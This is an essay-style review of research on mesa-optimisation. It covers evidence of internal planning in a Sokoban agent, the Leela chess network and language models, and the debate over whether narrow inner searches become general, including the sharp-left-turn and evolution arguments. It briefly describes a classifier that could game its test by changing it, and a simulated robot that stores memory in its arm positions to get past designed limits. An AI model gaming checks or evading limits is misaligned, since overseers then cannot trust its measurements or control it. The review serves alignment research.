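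### How the agent builds a plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside the network that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles to gain thinking time. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights and worked out much of how it makes a plan.

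The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and judged that 59 stored planned paths. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. They then erased the information that groups of channels carried from one turn to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The size of the groups explains only part of the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%.

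The plan forms roughly as follows:

1. The network marks squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small blocks of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend these marks into paths. The paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Separate weights turn corners, but they are weaker, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another path grow.
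4. Where two paths compete at the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

Several experiments supported this account. When the researchers made the negative numbers at some walls positive, the network planned a path straight through them. When they removed the connections that let two directions suppress each other, two equally good paths both stayed active. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, contained the same main mechanisms.

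Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. There is a good case for calling its algorithm a search, since it builds routes, abandons those that fail and chooses among the rest. Its objective is harder to identify. The researchers point to the numbers in the path channels, which behave somewhat like estimates of value, because targets spread positive numbers along a route and obstacles spread negative ones.

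However, these numbers do not quite match the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, but the path channels do not record how long a route is. The agent tends to choose short routes because a short path usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Its tendency to choose short routes therefore comes from how the search runs, not from an objective that scores routes by length. The 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so the network is a borderline mesa-optimiser, though it is probably the best example anyone has described in detail.

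### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a more complicated game, so Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, is harder to analyse. Jenner and colleagues found the first evidence that it looks ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

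The researchers' main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on the same board with one small change that affected the best move, such as a missing piece. They copied the network's activity for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. A large fall meant that the original activity there held information the network needed.

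The square where the solver's second move (the third move overall) would land was unusually important. Patching that square at layer 10 would, on average, lower a 50% probability of choosing the correct first move to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares without an obvious role would lower it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting the single number that controlled this link had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

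The puzzles favoured look-ahead, so the results do not show how often Leela uses it in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compared it with others. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, and the results suggest that the network may compare several lines. Even patching the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

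Cruz also found weak traces of the seventh move. The same attention head carried information back from the third, fifth or seventh move when the squares involved followed a similar pattern. This suggests that the network can reuse one method at different distances. However, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, which is not clearly distinct from search in a network that has learned patterns for handling future moves.

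### When the network drops the right answer

Even if Leela's look-ahead is a search, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. The network's rating on the Elo scale of chess strength rose from 609 after its first layer to 1,670 after its second-to-last and 2,268 at the end.

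In many puzzles, though, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in them: a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and patching the squares of future moves had similar effects. Nearly half of these forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

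The network seems to have abandoned these solutions because they looked dangerous. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers measured how much each layer favoured moves that improved features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the last layers favoured safe play. They then altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

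Leela learns to imitate the results of a separate search program. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so the training objective was not at fault. A preference for safety probably helps the network in most games but leads to wrong moves in these unusual positions. The researchers did not find out exactly how the weights produce this preference, and they ran the steering experiments on only one network.

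When Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela the positions that would follow the correct move and the move it had chosen instead, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. An ideal mesa-optimiser would choose whichever move its objective scored highest. Leela contains something like a search and a good way of scoring positions, but habits can override both, so when we find a search inside a network, we still don't know how much of the network's behaviour it controls.

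### Networks that learn while they run

Other research has found networks that contain a learning algorithm. An early example is *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), in which Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The networks received their previous actions and rewards as inputs. After training, the researchers froze the weights, but a network given new slot machines still tried them out and came to favour the better ones. Reinforcement learning had produced a second learning procedure, which ran in the network's changing activity and could differ from the first.

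In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences, each with its own hidden rule. As a trained network read a sequence, its internal calculations closely matched gradient descent on its prediction errors so far. This extends the idea that a layer of self-attention can perform one step of gradient descent on a set of examples.

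Von Oswald and others later built such an optimiser into a network on purpose. Their MesaNet, published in 2025, is a language model whose layers repeatedly solve a small regression problem. From each item $i$ in the text so far, a layer computes two lists of numbers, $k_i$ and $v_i$. Leaving aside details such as how much weight it gives to older items, it then finds the grid of numbers $W$ that minimises

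$$\sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large numbers. The layer uses the resulting $W$ to compute its output, and solves the problem again when the next item arrives. Models with about a billion parameters predicted text better than earlier recurrent designs, but they needed more computation to run. Since the designers put the optimiser there, MesaNet is not evidence that gradient descent would find one. It does suggest that an inner optimiser can lower the loss on ordinary text, so training could have something to gain by finding one.

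Researchers disagree about whether inner learners like these are mesa-optimisers. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term, and they have a reasonable case, because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser. A trained network that runs gradient descent would therefore seem to contain one. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that minimising a regression error is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues also consider this kind of learning quite distinct from look-ahead.

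The options open to the inner learner explain much of the disagreement. In von Oswald's transformers, it chooses between settings of a small prediction rule and scores them by their errors on numbers the network has already read. None of these settings is a plan to change anything outside the network, so if the inner objective differs from the base objective, the network will probably make worse predictions rather than competently pursue the wrong goal.

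It is also unclear whether the network represents an objective at all. In the one-step case, the transformer multiplies and adds numbers to follow the slope of the error, but it never has to calculate the error itself. The objective is arguably implicit in the update rule, but that would not count as "explicitly represented" on a strict reading.

The objection about predictions does not apply to the networks that Wang and Botvinick studied, because these networks take actions and respond to the resulting rewards. But it is less clear what was happening inside them. Jenner and colleagues note that many studies of networks that learn this way test behaviour and not mechanisms. A fixed rule such as "repeat an action that was rewarded and switch after several failures" would also produce some improvement on slot machines. The training made an inner learner fairly likely in any case, since a network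 could do well only by adjusting to each new set of machines. These results support the claim that training can find an inner optimiser, but they are little evidence about whether it would have goals in the world.

### Planning a rhyme

Training a language model on text doesn't require rewarding it for searching. The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" ready as possible rhymes before writing the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed as well as its ending, from a comparison with a starving rabbit to a phrase about a powerful habit. When they inserted an unrelated word, such as "green", the model produced that word instead of a correct rhyme.

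Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they measured the average difference in a model's activity at the end of lines with each rhyme. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity at a single point at the end of a new first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without this change, though a few that were weak at rhyming did much worse.

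Maar and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to supply the missing word. All the models chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have carried some hint of it. Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning was universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

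That seems too strong. Most of the models responded to steering mainly at the last word of the first line. A model needs information about how that word sounds to rhyme with it later, so changing the information there may do little more than replace the word it has to rhyme with. The line break that follows has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there is better evidence of a plan. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

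A later experiment shows how easy it is to mistake stored information for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one word later. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, there was no clear difference.

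Ma and Rui then patched in activity from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs of couplets. Around layer 30, the effect of patching at the last word fell sharply as the effect at the line break rose, so the model seems to move the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. Patching at the line break had almost no effect in any other model tested, even Llama 3.1 70B, which had the information there but used the copy at the last word.

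### How far ahead language models plan

A model that stores a rhyme but does nothing to prepare for it is only partly planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this preparation in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. When choosing between "a" and "an", the two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and suppressing its internal features for the coming noun made its choices less accurate. Strengthening those features in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its choices, even in some medium-sized models.

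Some smaller models computed the later word but could not use it in time to choose the correct earlier word. For example, they could calculate that one dog was left but would write "there are 1 dog".

Couplets were much harder. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new words leading up to it made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The models usually seemed to write the start of the second line with little planning for its ending. Near the end, they detected that the line was almost over and took the rhyme sound from the first line.

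This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. The results may differ partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two sets of words, which could have hidden a small effect of the words themselves. The two results would also be compatible if the models prepared only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some evidence of this. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night", and strengthening such features while a model continued a children's story sometimes produced the whole phrase.

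Nainani and colleagues found similar planning in code. They examined 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduced the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The model planned some parts of a program this way and improvised others, and could switch between the two from one word to the next. The version without instruction training also planned, but less successfully.

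Ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan further. During training, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model predicted a bad one. A model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" will still see "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. These experiments do not settle how much newer models plan, since most used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and none measured planning that a model writes out.

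### Narrow searches among heuristics

The searches found so far mostly use mechanisms specific to one task. The Sokoban agent has channels for pushing boxes in four directions, and it extends paths from boxes and targets because its weights respond to those objects. Taufeeque and colleagues describe nothing that would let someone give the same search a different kind of goal.

Leela's look-ahead likewise depends on the rules of chess. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads whose connections resemble knight moves, 27 that resemble bishop moves and 29 that resemble rook moves. They then stopped the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's square. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the effect was large enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. Cruz reports that the importance of other heads depends on whether a position leads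 to checkmate.

Two studies of language models found that planning relied on different mechanisms for different tasks, although models with a much wider range of tasks might be expected to have a more general planner. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that used a planned rhyme and accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for completing couplets.

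These methods are somewhat biased towards finding narrow searches. A probe for box pushes can find only plans about box pushes, and an experiment on rhymes will miss a planner that the model uses for something else. A general search could also be spread across so much of a network that removing any single part would have little effect. The evidence that narrow searches exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that general ones do not.

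In all these networks, search is also mixed with simpler rules. The Sokoban agent favours straight paths, Leela abandons sacrifices that it has correctly calculated, and Gemma-2-2B writes much of its code without planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen think language models acquire planning piecemeal because each kind of planning takes up some of a model's limited capacity. In their view, training therefore produces the kinds that reduce the loss most and leaves the rest to simpler methods. If so, a larger model would first gain more separate planning abilities, and would need some further pressure to combine them.

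## Whether a narrow search would become general

The Sokoban agent can plan a path for any box on almost any board, but it can't be given any other goal for the boxes. Step 3 of the argument requires a search like this to become one that accepts a wide class of goals. Wentworth gives the most detailed reasons for expecting this, starting with the fact that people already have such an ability. Wentworth's example is a man whose job over a couple of years included a great variety of tasks, most of which he did only once, and did decently. He evidently didn't need to practise planning for each goal separately.

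### Searches inside searches

Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle might first work out how to reach Sacramento, and then how to go on from there. Each part is itself a route-finding problem, so a planner that accepts any start and destination can run itself on the parts, with Sacramento in place of Seattle as the first destination. Wentworth calls such a search retargetable. A planner that could only find routes to Seattle would need separate planners for stops such as Sacramento and Portland.

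Hubinger and colleagues argued that a preference for compact networks favours an inner search over stored responses. Wentworth adds that the same preference favours a search that takes its goal as an input over one with a fixed goal, because the network can then use the same search for a problem and all its subproblems.

Search is too slow to be useful without heuristics to guide it, and heuristics tend to be specialised. For example, straight-line distance helps with planning a road journey but not with moderating an online debate. If every new goal required new heuristics, a general planner would have little advantage over a collection of narrow ones.

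The first of Wentworth's two answers is that a planner can produce heuristics automatically by dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. Computer scientists call this problem relaxation.

On an invented map, the goal lies 100 km east of the start. One road leads 20 km east to town A, 80 km from the goal in a straight line. Another leads 10 km west to town B, 110 km from the goal. The planner hasn't searched the roads beyond either town. If it drops the rule that cars must stay on roads, it can treat the rest of each trip as a straight line, which gives totals of 100 km through A and 120 km through B. It therefore searches beyond A first.

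The road from A winds for 50 km to town C, 45 km short of the goal. That raises the estimate to 115 km, still below the 120 km estimate for B. The road from C to the goal is 48 km long, so the whole route is 118 km. Removing a constraint can't make the best solution longer, so every route through B must be at least 120 km, and the planner can stop without searching beyond B.

This heuristic came from deleting a rule, so nobody had to teach it to the planner. It also works for other destinations. If the new goal is 60 km west of B, the same deletion gives 70 km through B and 110 km through A, so the planner searches west. The shopper who finds a free slot in the diary before thinking about shops does something similar by ignoring every constraint except time.

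Wentworth's second answer is that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with very little free time should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. The same rule is less useful when their days are empty, whatever they are planning. In a maze, knowing which corridors are dead ends helps for almost any pair of start and end points.

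Wentworth's reason is that goals change while the constraints stay the same. The laws of physics, the laws of the country and the number of hours in a day apply to all of a person's plans, and often the same few constraints limit what the person can do. Many plans also share subproblems, such as getting money, so a planner can store the solutions and reuse them.

Wentworth expects training to favour these general parts if the network can represent them and if its environment varies enough. The argument depends heavily on the second condition, because splitting a problem into subproblems only requires a planner to accept the kinds of goal that the problem splits into. A long drive splits into shorter drives, so a planner that can only plan drives is enough. It can be retargeted to any town on the map, but not to tasks other than driving.

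Tasks with dissimilar parts create the pressure for a search to accept other kinds of goal. A delivery to Seattle might require the driver to find fuel, replace a tyre and persuade a warehouse to open late. A single mechanism that planned all of these would be general in the sense that step 3 needs. Variety within a task may therefore matter as much as the number of tasks.

### A thousand games

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, argues that rich environments provide this kind of variety and so push models towards agency. Ruthenis starts with an agent trained to play the platform game CoinRun, in which researchers could interpret the features of only one layer. The rules of CoinRun never change, so Ruthenis thinks the agent had no reason to learn more than a set of tricks for that game.

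Suppose that an agent has to play 1,000 games, each with different rules. Programmers could train 1,000 specialists and a manager that picks the right one, but this would take a lot of memory. Ruthenis thinks of a single agent with the same skills as a compressed summary of the specialists. The summary leaves out the details in which they differ and keeps what they share, which is that each of them wins. The resulting agent takes in a set of rules and chooses actions because they lead to winning. It could probably play a 1,001st game, which the manager and its specialists could not.

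Ruthenis thinks the real world resembles the thousand games because it has layers. Biology depends on chemistry but has different regularities. Even in pure mathematics, people treat cosine as an object with its own properties and don't go back to the axioms each time. An agent exploring such a domain can't know how many layers it will meet, so its training can't supply a specialist for each. It has to work out new rules as it goes, and Ruthenis doubts that it could tell whether it was doing well without some inner notion of a goal. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be a mesa-optimiser, even one that has studied only mathematics.

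The weak step is inferring a shared mechanism from a shared property. Locks, guard dogs and passwords all keep people out, but removing the details in which they differ would not leave a compact universal barrier. The thousand specialists all score highly, but whether they share any mechanism depends on the games.

Ruthenis also defined an optimiser, for this argument, as a learner that can pick up the rules of effectively any environment and do well in it, and called it "general by definition". A reader replied that a square circle is also square and circular by definition, arguing that generality and efficiency conflict. To predict the Earth's orbit with little computation, a model should treat the planet as a single point, but it then loses information needed to answer other questions. Ruthenis attributes the generality to the ability to switch between such descriptions. This answer is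 coherent, but it leaves open how much computation the switching takes.

Another reader asked why a calculator would come to care about anything except arithmetic. Ruthenis replied that the claim was about general theorem-provers, which may have to invent whole fields of mathematics. He conceded that such a system wasn't certain to apply its goals to the real world.

### What generality costs

A planner for one kind of task can have the facts of that task built into its weights, while a general planner has to take them in as inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow planner takes 300 weights. A general one takes 2,000, plus 100 for each kind of task to translate the task into a form it can use. For $k$ kinds of task, the general planner is more compact when

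$$2{,}000 + 100k < 300k,$$

which means more than ten kinds. With four kinds, the narrow planners take 1,200 weights and the general one takes 2,400. With fifty, they take 15,000 and 7,000. If the general planner also runs more slowly on each task, as seems likely, the break-even point is higher.

This comparison is between finished networks. Like the compression argument for search itself, it doesn't show that gradient descent would reach the general planner. A network that meets an eleventh kind of task may already have ten planners that work, and gradient descent would have to replace them with a general planner that is worse than all of them while it is half built. Several narrow planners might instead come to share parts, such as a routine for comparing two options, and gradually become more general. That seems easier, but it may stop at any point where further sharing no longer lowers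 the loss.

More training on Sokoban would not train the Sokoban agent to accept other kinds of goal, because accepting them would earn it no extra reward. So an inner search has no general tendency to broaden just because training continues. This doesn't contradict Wentworth or Ruthenis, whose arguments both require a varied environment.

A model might also become very capable using only specialised components. One participant in the online debate over search in language models thought that these models ran many small, highly specialised searches, and saw no reason why progress would ever replace them with something different in kind. Another expected a gradual shift. As problems become less familiar, a model's heuristics help it less and search helps it more, so it searches for more purposes and may eventually rely on one general method. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour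 for a long time.

### Convergent rationality

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger called the belief behind many of these arguments the convergent rationality thesis. According to this thesis, AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, where "rational" means roughly choosing actions for their consequences. A narrow search that became general would be an example.

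Krueger illustrates the thesis with an ordinary classifier. Better predictions alone usually can't bring its accuracy to 100%, because some examples are too ambiguous for anyone to label reliably. But the classifier could reach 100% by changing the test to contain only dogs and answering "dog" every time. A system that chose actions for their effect on its accuracy would make this change if it had the chance. In Krueger's experience, classifiers trained by gradient descent don't seem to do so even when they can. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and pressure from training.

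Krueger suspects that this strong version is wrong. A partly rational system may improve forever without acquiring a kind of rationality that it lacked at the start, just as someone who keeps adding 1 to a number never reaches infinity. Rationality also looks like a design choice to a programmer, who can build a system that considers only its next decision or hard-code a flawed model of the world into it. Humans are the most intelligent animals and are still irrational in many ways.

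But he thinks the best argument for the thesis is broadly correct. This is the argument from inner optimisers, that the simplest solution to a complex enough task is a more agent-like process that solves the task itself. He also warns that systems can get round the limits people set for them. OpenAI's developers, for example, believed that a simulated robot whose controller had no memory sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

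One critic found the general idea plausible but couldn't see what the thesis added to the simpler observation that people will build goal-directed systems because they want things done. Krueger insists that the two are different, and thinks deliberate construction is the larger risk. The difference matters for step 3 because, if people build general planners on purpose, many may exist without any narrow search having broadened by itself.

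### The human leap

Human evolution is the usual evidence that even a little generality can make a system much more capable. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* uses it to argue that the first real optimiser in a network would have a large capability overhang, meaning it could do far more with the available resources than the system around it was doing. Hominids went from small tribes to a worldwide technological civilisation in very little evolutionary time. The essay describes humans as "nearly the dumbest possible species capable of iterating on cultural knowledge", and this was enough for them to do many things evolution had never prepared them for.

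The essay's story depends on how much better the optimising circuit is than competing circuits. A circuit that was only slightly better would need all its capacity for the task, but one that was much better would have some left over and could use it to process information about other things, including the process that was selecting it.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some team will eventually train a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn", and predicts that whatever had kept the system's behaviour acceptable would not extend along with its abilities.

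Soares's reason is that good capabilities form a sort of attractor. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, because the same simple logic underlies them, much as arithmetic underlies both counting apples and sharing them out. A system that gets close enough to these capabilities goes on to acquire them. But Soares sees no comparable force pulling the system's goal towards what the programmers wanted.

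He isn't talking about recursive self-improvement. Humans can't redesign their own brains and have still left the other animals far behind.

If capability is an attractor, step 3 becomes much easier to believe, because it would hardly matter how narrow a search was at first as long as training kept pushing it to improve. Wentworth's point about heuristics makes the idea more concrete by explaining why lessons learned for one goal would serve another, but it doesn't establish a threshold beyond which other capabilities follow quickly. Soares relies mainly on the human case to support that claim, and he says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it.

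### What culture did

The most influential reply is that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope distinguishes evolution, which changes a species' genes slightly each generation, from the learning that each animal's brain does throughout its life. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans found a way to pass some of it on, so it began to accumulate across generations.

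Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. On this account, brains could have improved quite smoothly, and the sudden change came when some of what they learned began to survive from one generation to the next.

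Training a network involves no such waste, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the last one left. Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to create an inner learner, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Nobody has a reason to do this. In one well-known method that puts one learner inside another, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

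This is a strong objection to the overhang argument in particular. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* itself attributes the human leap mostly to culture, which gives little reason to expect a similar leap from a circuit that improves during training. Pope also thinks humans became broadly capable because culture gave them more and more to learn from. If so, we shouldn't expect a model to suddenly become general unless its training data expands to match. He still allows that AI could progress very fast by a different mechanism, for example if AIs took over much of AI research.

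Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that the human case must still count as some evidence. If civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes throughout, everyone would think a sharp left turn in AI less likely. Since the opposite happened, he argued, we should think it more likely.

The logic is correct, but it doesn't say how much more likely. Suppose that someone starts with a 20% belief that optimisers have a general tendency to leap, and that this tendency would have made the human leap certain. The size of the update then depends on how likely the leap would have been without it. The figures are invented:

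| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the leap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope's view is close to the bottom row. He thinks that once people could pass on what they learned, the leap was nearly inevitable, and he called Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible. He places Soares near the top row. So the two sides could agree about how evidence works and still disagree completely about evolution, because they differ on how well culture explains the leap.

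Mowshowitz's second reply, which seems to me the better one, is that AIs that help to train other AIs, or that look for data to learn from, would be doing much the same as humans who teach their children. If accumulated culture made humans general, this is some reason to expect AIs with a similar process to become general too. But that process would involve many models and training runs, rather than a search broadening inside one network.

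### How well anyone understands it

Pope's argument depends on a fairly confident account of what culture did. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on this dispute, cites Jan Kulveit's objection that there is no agreement on which human innovation mattered most. It could have been symbolic language, better imitation or new kinds of social organisation.

Kulveit points out that animals have many ways of passing on more than their genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it. Kulveit reads this as a lot of machinery for learning by imitation. If the benefits of passing on knowledge were easy to get, it is suspicious that only humans got them.

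Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on plenty of information but hadn't yet found something worth passing on. Kulveit imagines a 128-bit magic spell that gives a 50% fitness advantage to anyone who repeats it exactly. A species might have the memory and voice to use the spell for a million years before somebody stumbles on the words and the species suddenly leaps ahead. If human history was anything like that, a leap doesn't require a vast store of wasted learning, and AI could make one too.

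One response is that the animal channels don't accumulate improvements. A beaver inherits a dam, but not a better method of building dams that its own offspring will improve again. Human culture does accumulate improvements, so each generation gets a bigger head start than the last. This response defends part of Pope's account, but it doesn't explain why accumulation began when it did.

The dates are hard to fit to any simple account of how humans became generally intelligent. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but agriculture began only about 12,000 years ago, and then arose independently in several parts of the world. One commenter suggested that evolution was still reorganising the brain for much of that time, after it had reached its modern size, which would have left little trace in the bones. If so, the change was partly in the brain, and it was slow on the scale of human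 generations. We have only this one example of a leap to general intelligence, and we don't know what caused it.

### A leap without an inner search

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but still expects something like a sharp left turn. He thinks Pope explains how people pass ideas on but neglects how they choose which ideas to keep and build on. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They would need no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense.

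AlphaZero can improve in the same open-ended way, since the rules of chess determine who won. In formal mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct. Human judgement isn't limited to such domains, and Byrnes thinks an AI would need comparably broad judgement to keep learning by itself about law, business or philosophy. In a comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he observed that people didn't know how to keep improving a language model's weights without limit, the way self-play improves AlphaZero's.

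Byrnes later judged that the models available to the public at the start of 2025 had hardly any of this ability. They could notice a mistake within a conversation but kept no permanent record of what they worked out. At that time no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since proved famous ones, so the gap has closed very quickly, at least in mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because programs can check proofs, so success there doesn't show how well the same models can judge ideas that no program can check.

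Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with an imagined designer called Ev, who creates humans, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns, they have much the same brains but also nuclear weapons and video games. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls her absence slack, meaning the room a learner has before anything corrects it. A model has little slack if it gets feedback on every output, and more if it reasons at length between rewards. A commenter objected that measuring slack wouldn't settle the dispute, because for people on Soares's side the question is whether humanity can and will do something with it. The essay proposes training some agents with frequent feedback and others with sparse feedback, then comparing how they behave in new situations, which would at least provide experimental evidence instead of an analogy.

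Byrnes's position supports step 3 less than it first appears to. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that people will probably design the crucial learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is good for producing very complicated things that take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. But a learning algorithm takes so much compute to run that testing millions of candidates is impractical, and it rests on a few fairly simple principles that people can work out.

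Byrnes therefore compared the human genome to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime to a training run. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. Any leap would come from somebody writing a better learning algorithm, and gradient descent would not need to turn a narrow search into a general one. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, an early large language model, could in a sense learn within its 96 layers, and that an automated process had produced this ability. He doubted that this was the kind of learning that general intelligence needs.

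### One broad model, or one broad search

The leading models of 2026 can write software, prove theorems and discuss medicine or law, and they accept goals in ordinary language. Taken as a whole, each comes close to being a general-purpose search by Wentworth's definition. People who doubted that training could produce such broad competence were wrong. Step 3, however, is about how a search develops inside a model, and a model can have broad abilities without containing a general-purpose search.

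Ruthenis's manager with a thousand specialists would also look general to anyone who tested it on those thousand games. Language models train on text about nearly everything people do, so one would expect wide competence from either a single planner or a very large collection of narrow ones. The informative test is a new game, but it is hard to find one for a model that has read so much. Even then, a model that did well might have done so by combining several old methods in a new way.

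Broad knowledge can also be less unified than it looks. In 2023, researchers reported that language models that had learned a fact in one direction often failed to recall it in the other. A model might be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, fail to name her son. Ruthenis took this as a sign that such models lacked a general intelligence that could reuse facts freely. Others replied that the same models could use a fact in both directions when it was in the prompt, and that people who learn definitions from flashcards often have to practise both directions too. Both broad knowledge and failures of this kind are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has general machinery.

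A model that reasons in writing can break a problem into parts, solve each with whatever specialised ability it has, and read back the results. The whole procedure may be very general even if each forward pass does something narrow. People have also described methods like "try a simpler version first" many times in the text that models learn from. A model may therefore have learned a general way of searching from human culture, without gradient descent having to develop one out of a smaller search.

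Language models learn much of human culture in training and don't have to build one from nothing, so one might expect no leap like the one humans made. But a new architecture that could make much better use of that culture would have all of it available from the start, and some participants in the dispute think this would make a leap sharper.

The earlier experiments on planning in language models suggest many separate planning mechanisms rather than one general search, but they used small models and simple tasks, so they don't settle the question. If disabling one component of a larger model made several kinds of planning fail together, that wouldn't settle it either, because they may all depend on the same knowledge of language. A more informative test would be to take the model's internal representation of a goal from one kind of task and insert it where the model plans another kind. If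 the model then made a sensible plan for the transplanted goal, that would be good evidence that the same search handles both kinds of task.

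## Whether an inner search keeps improving with more computation

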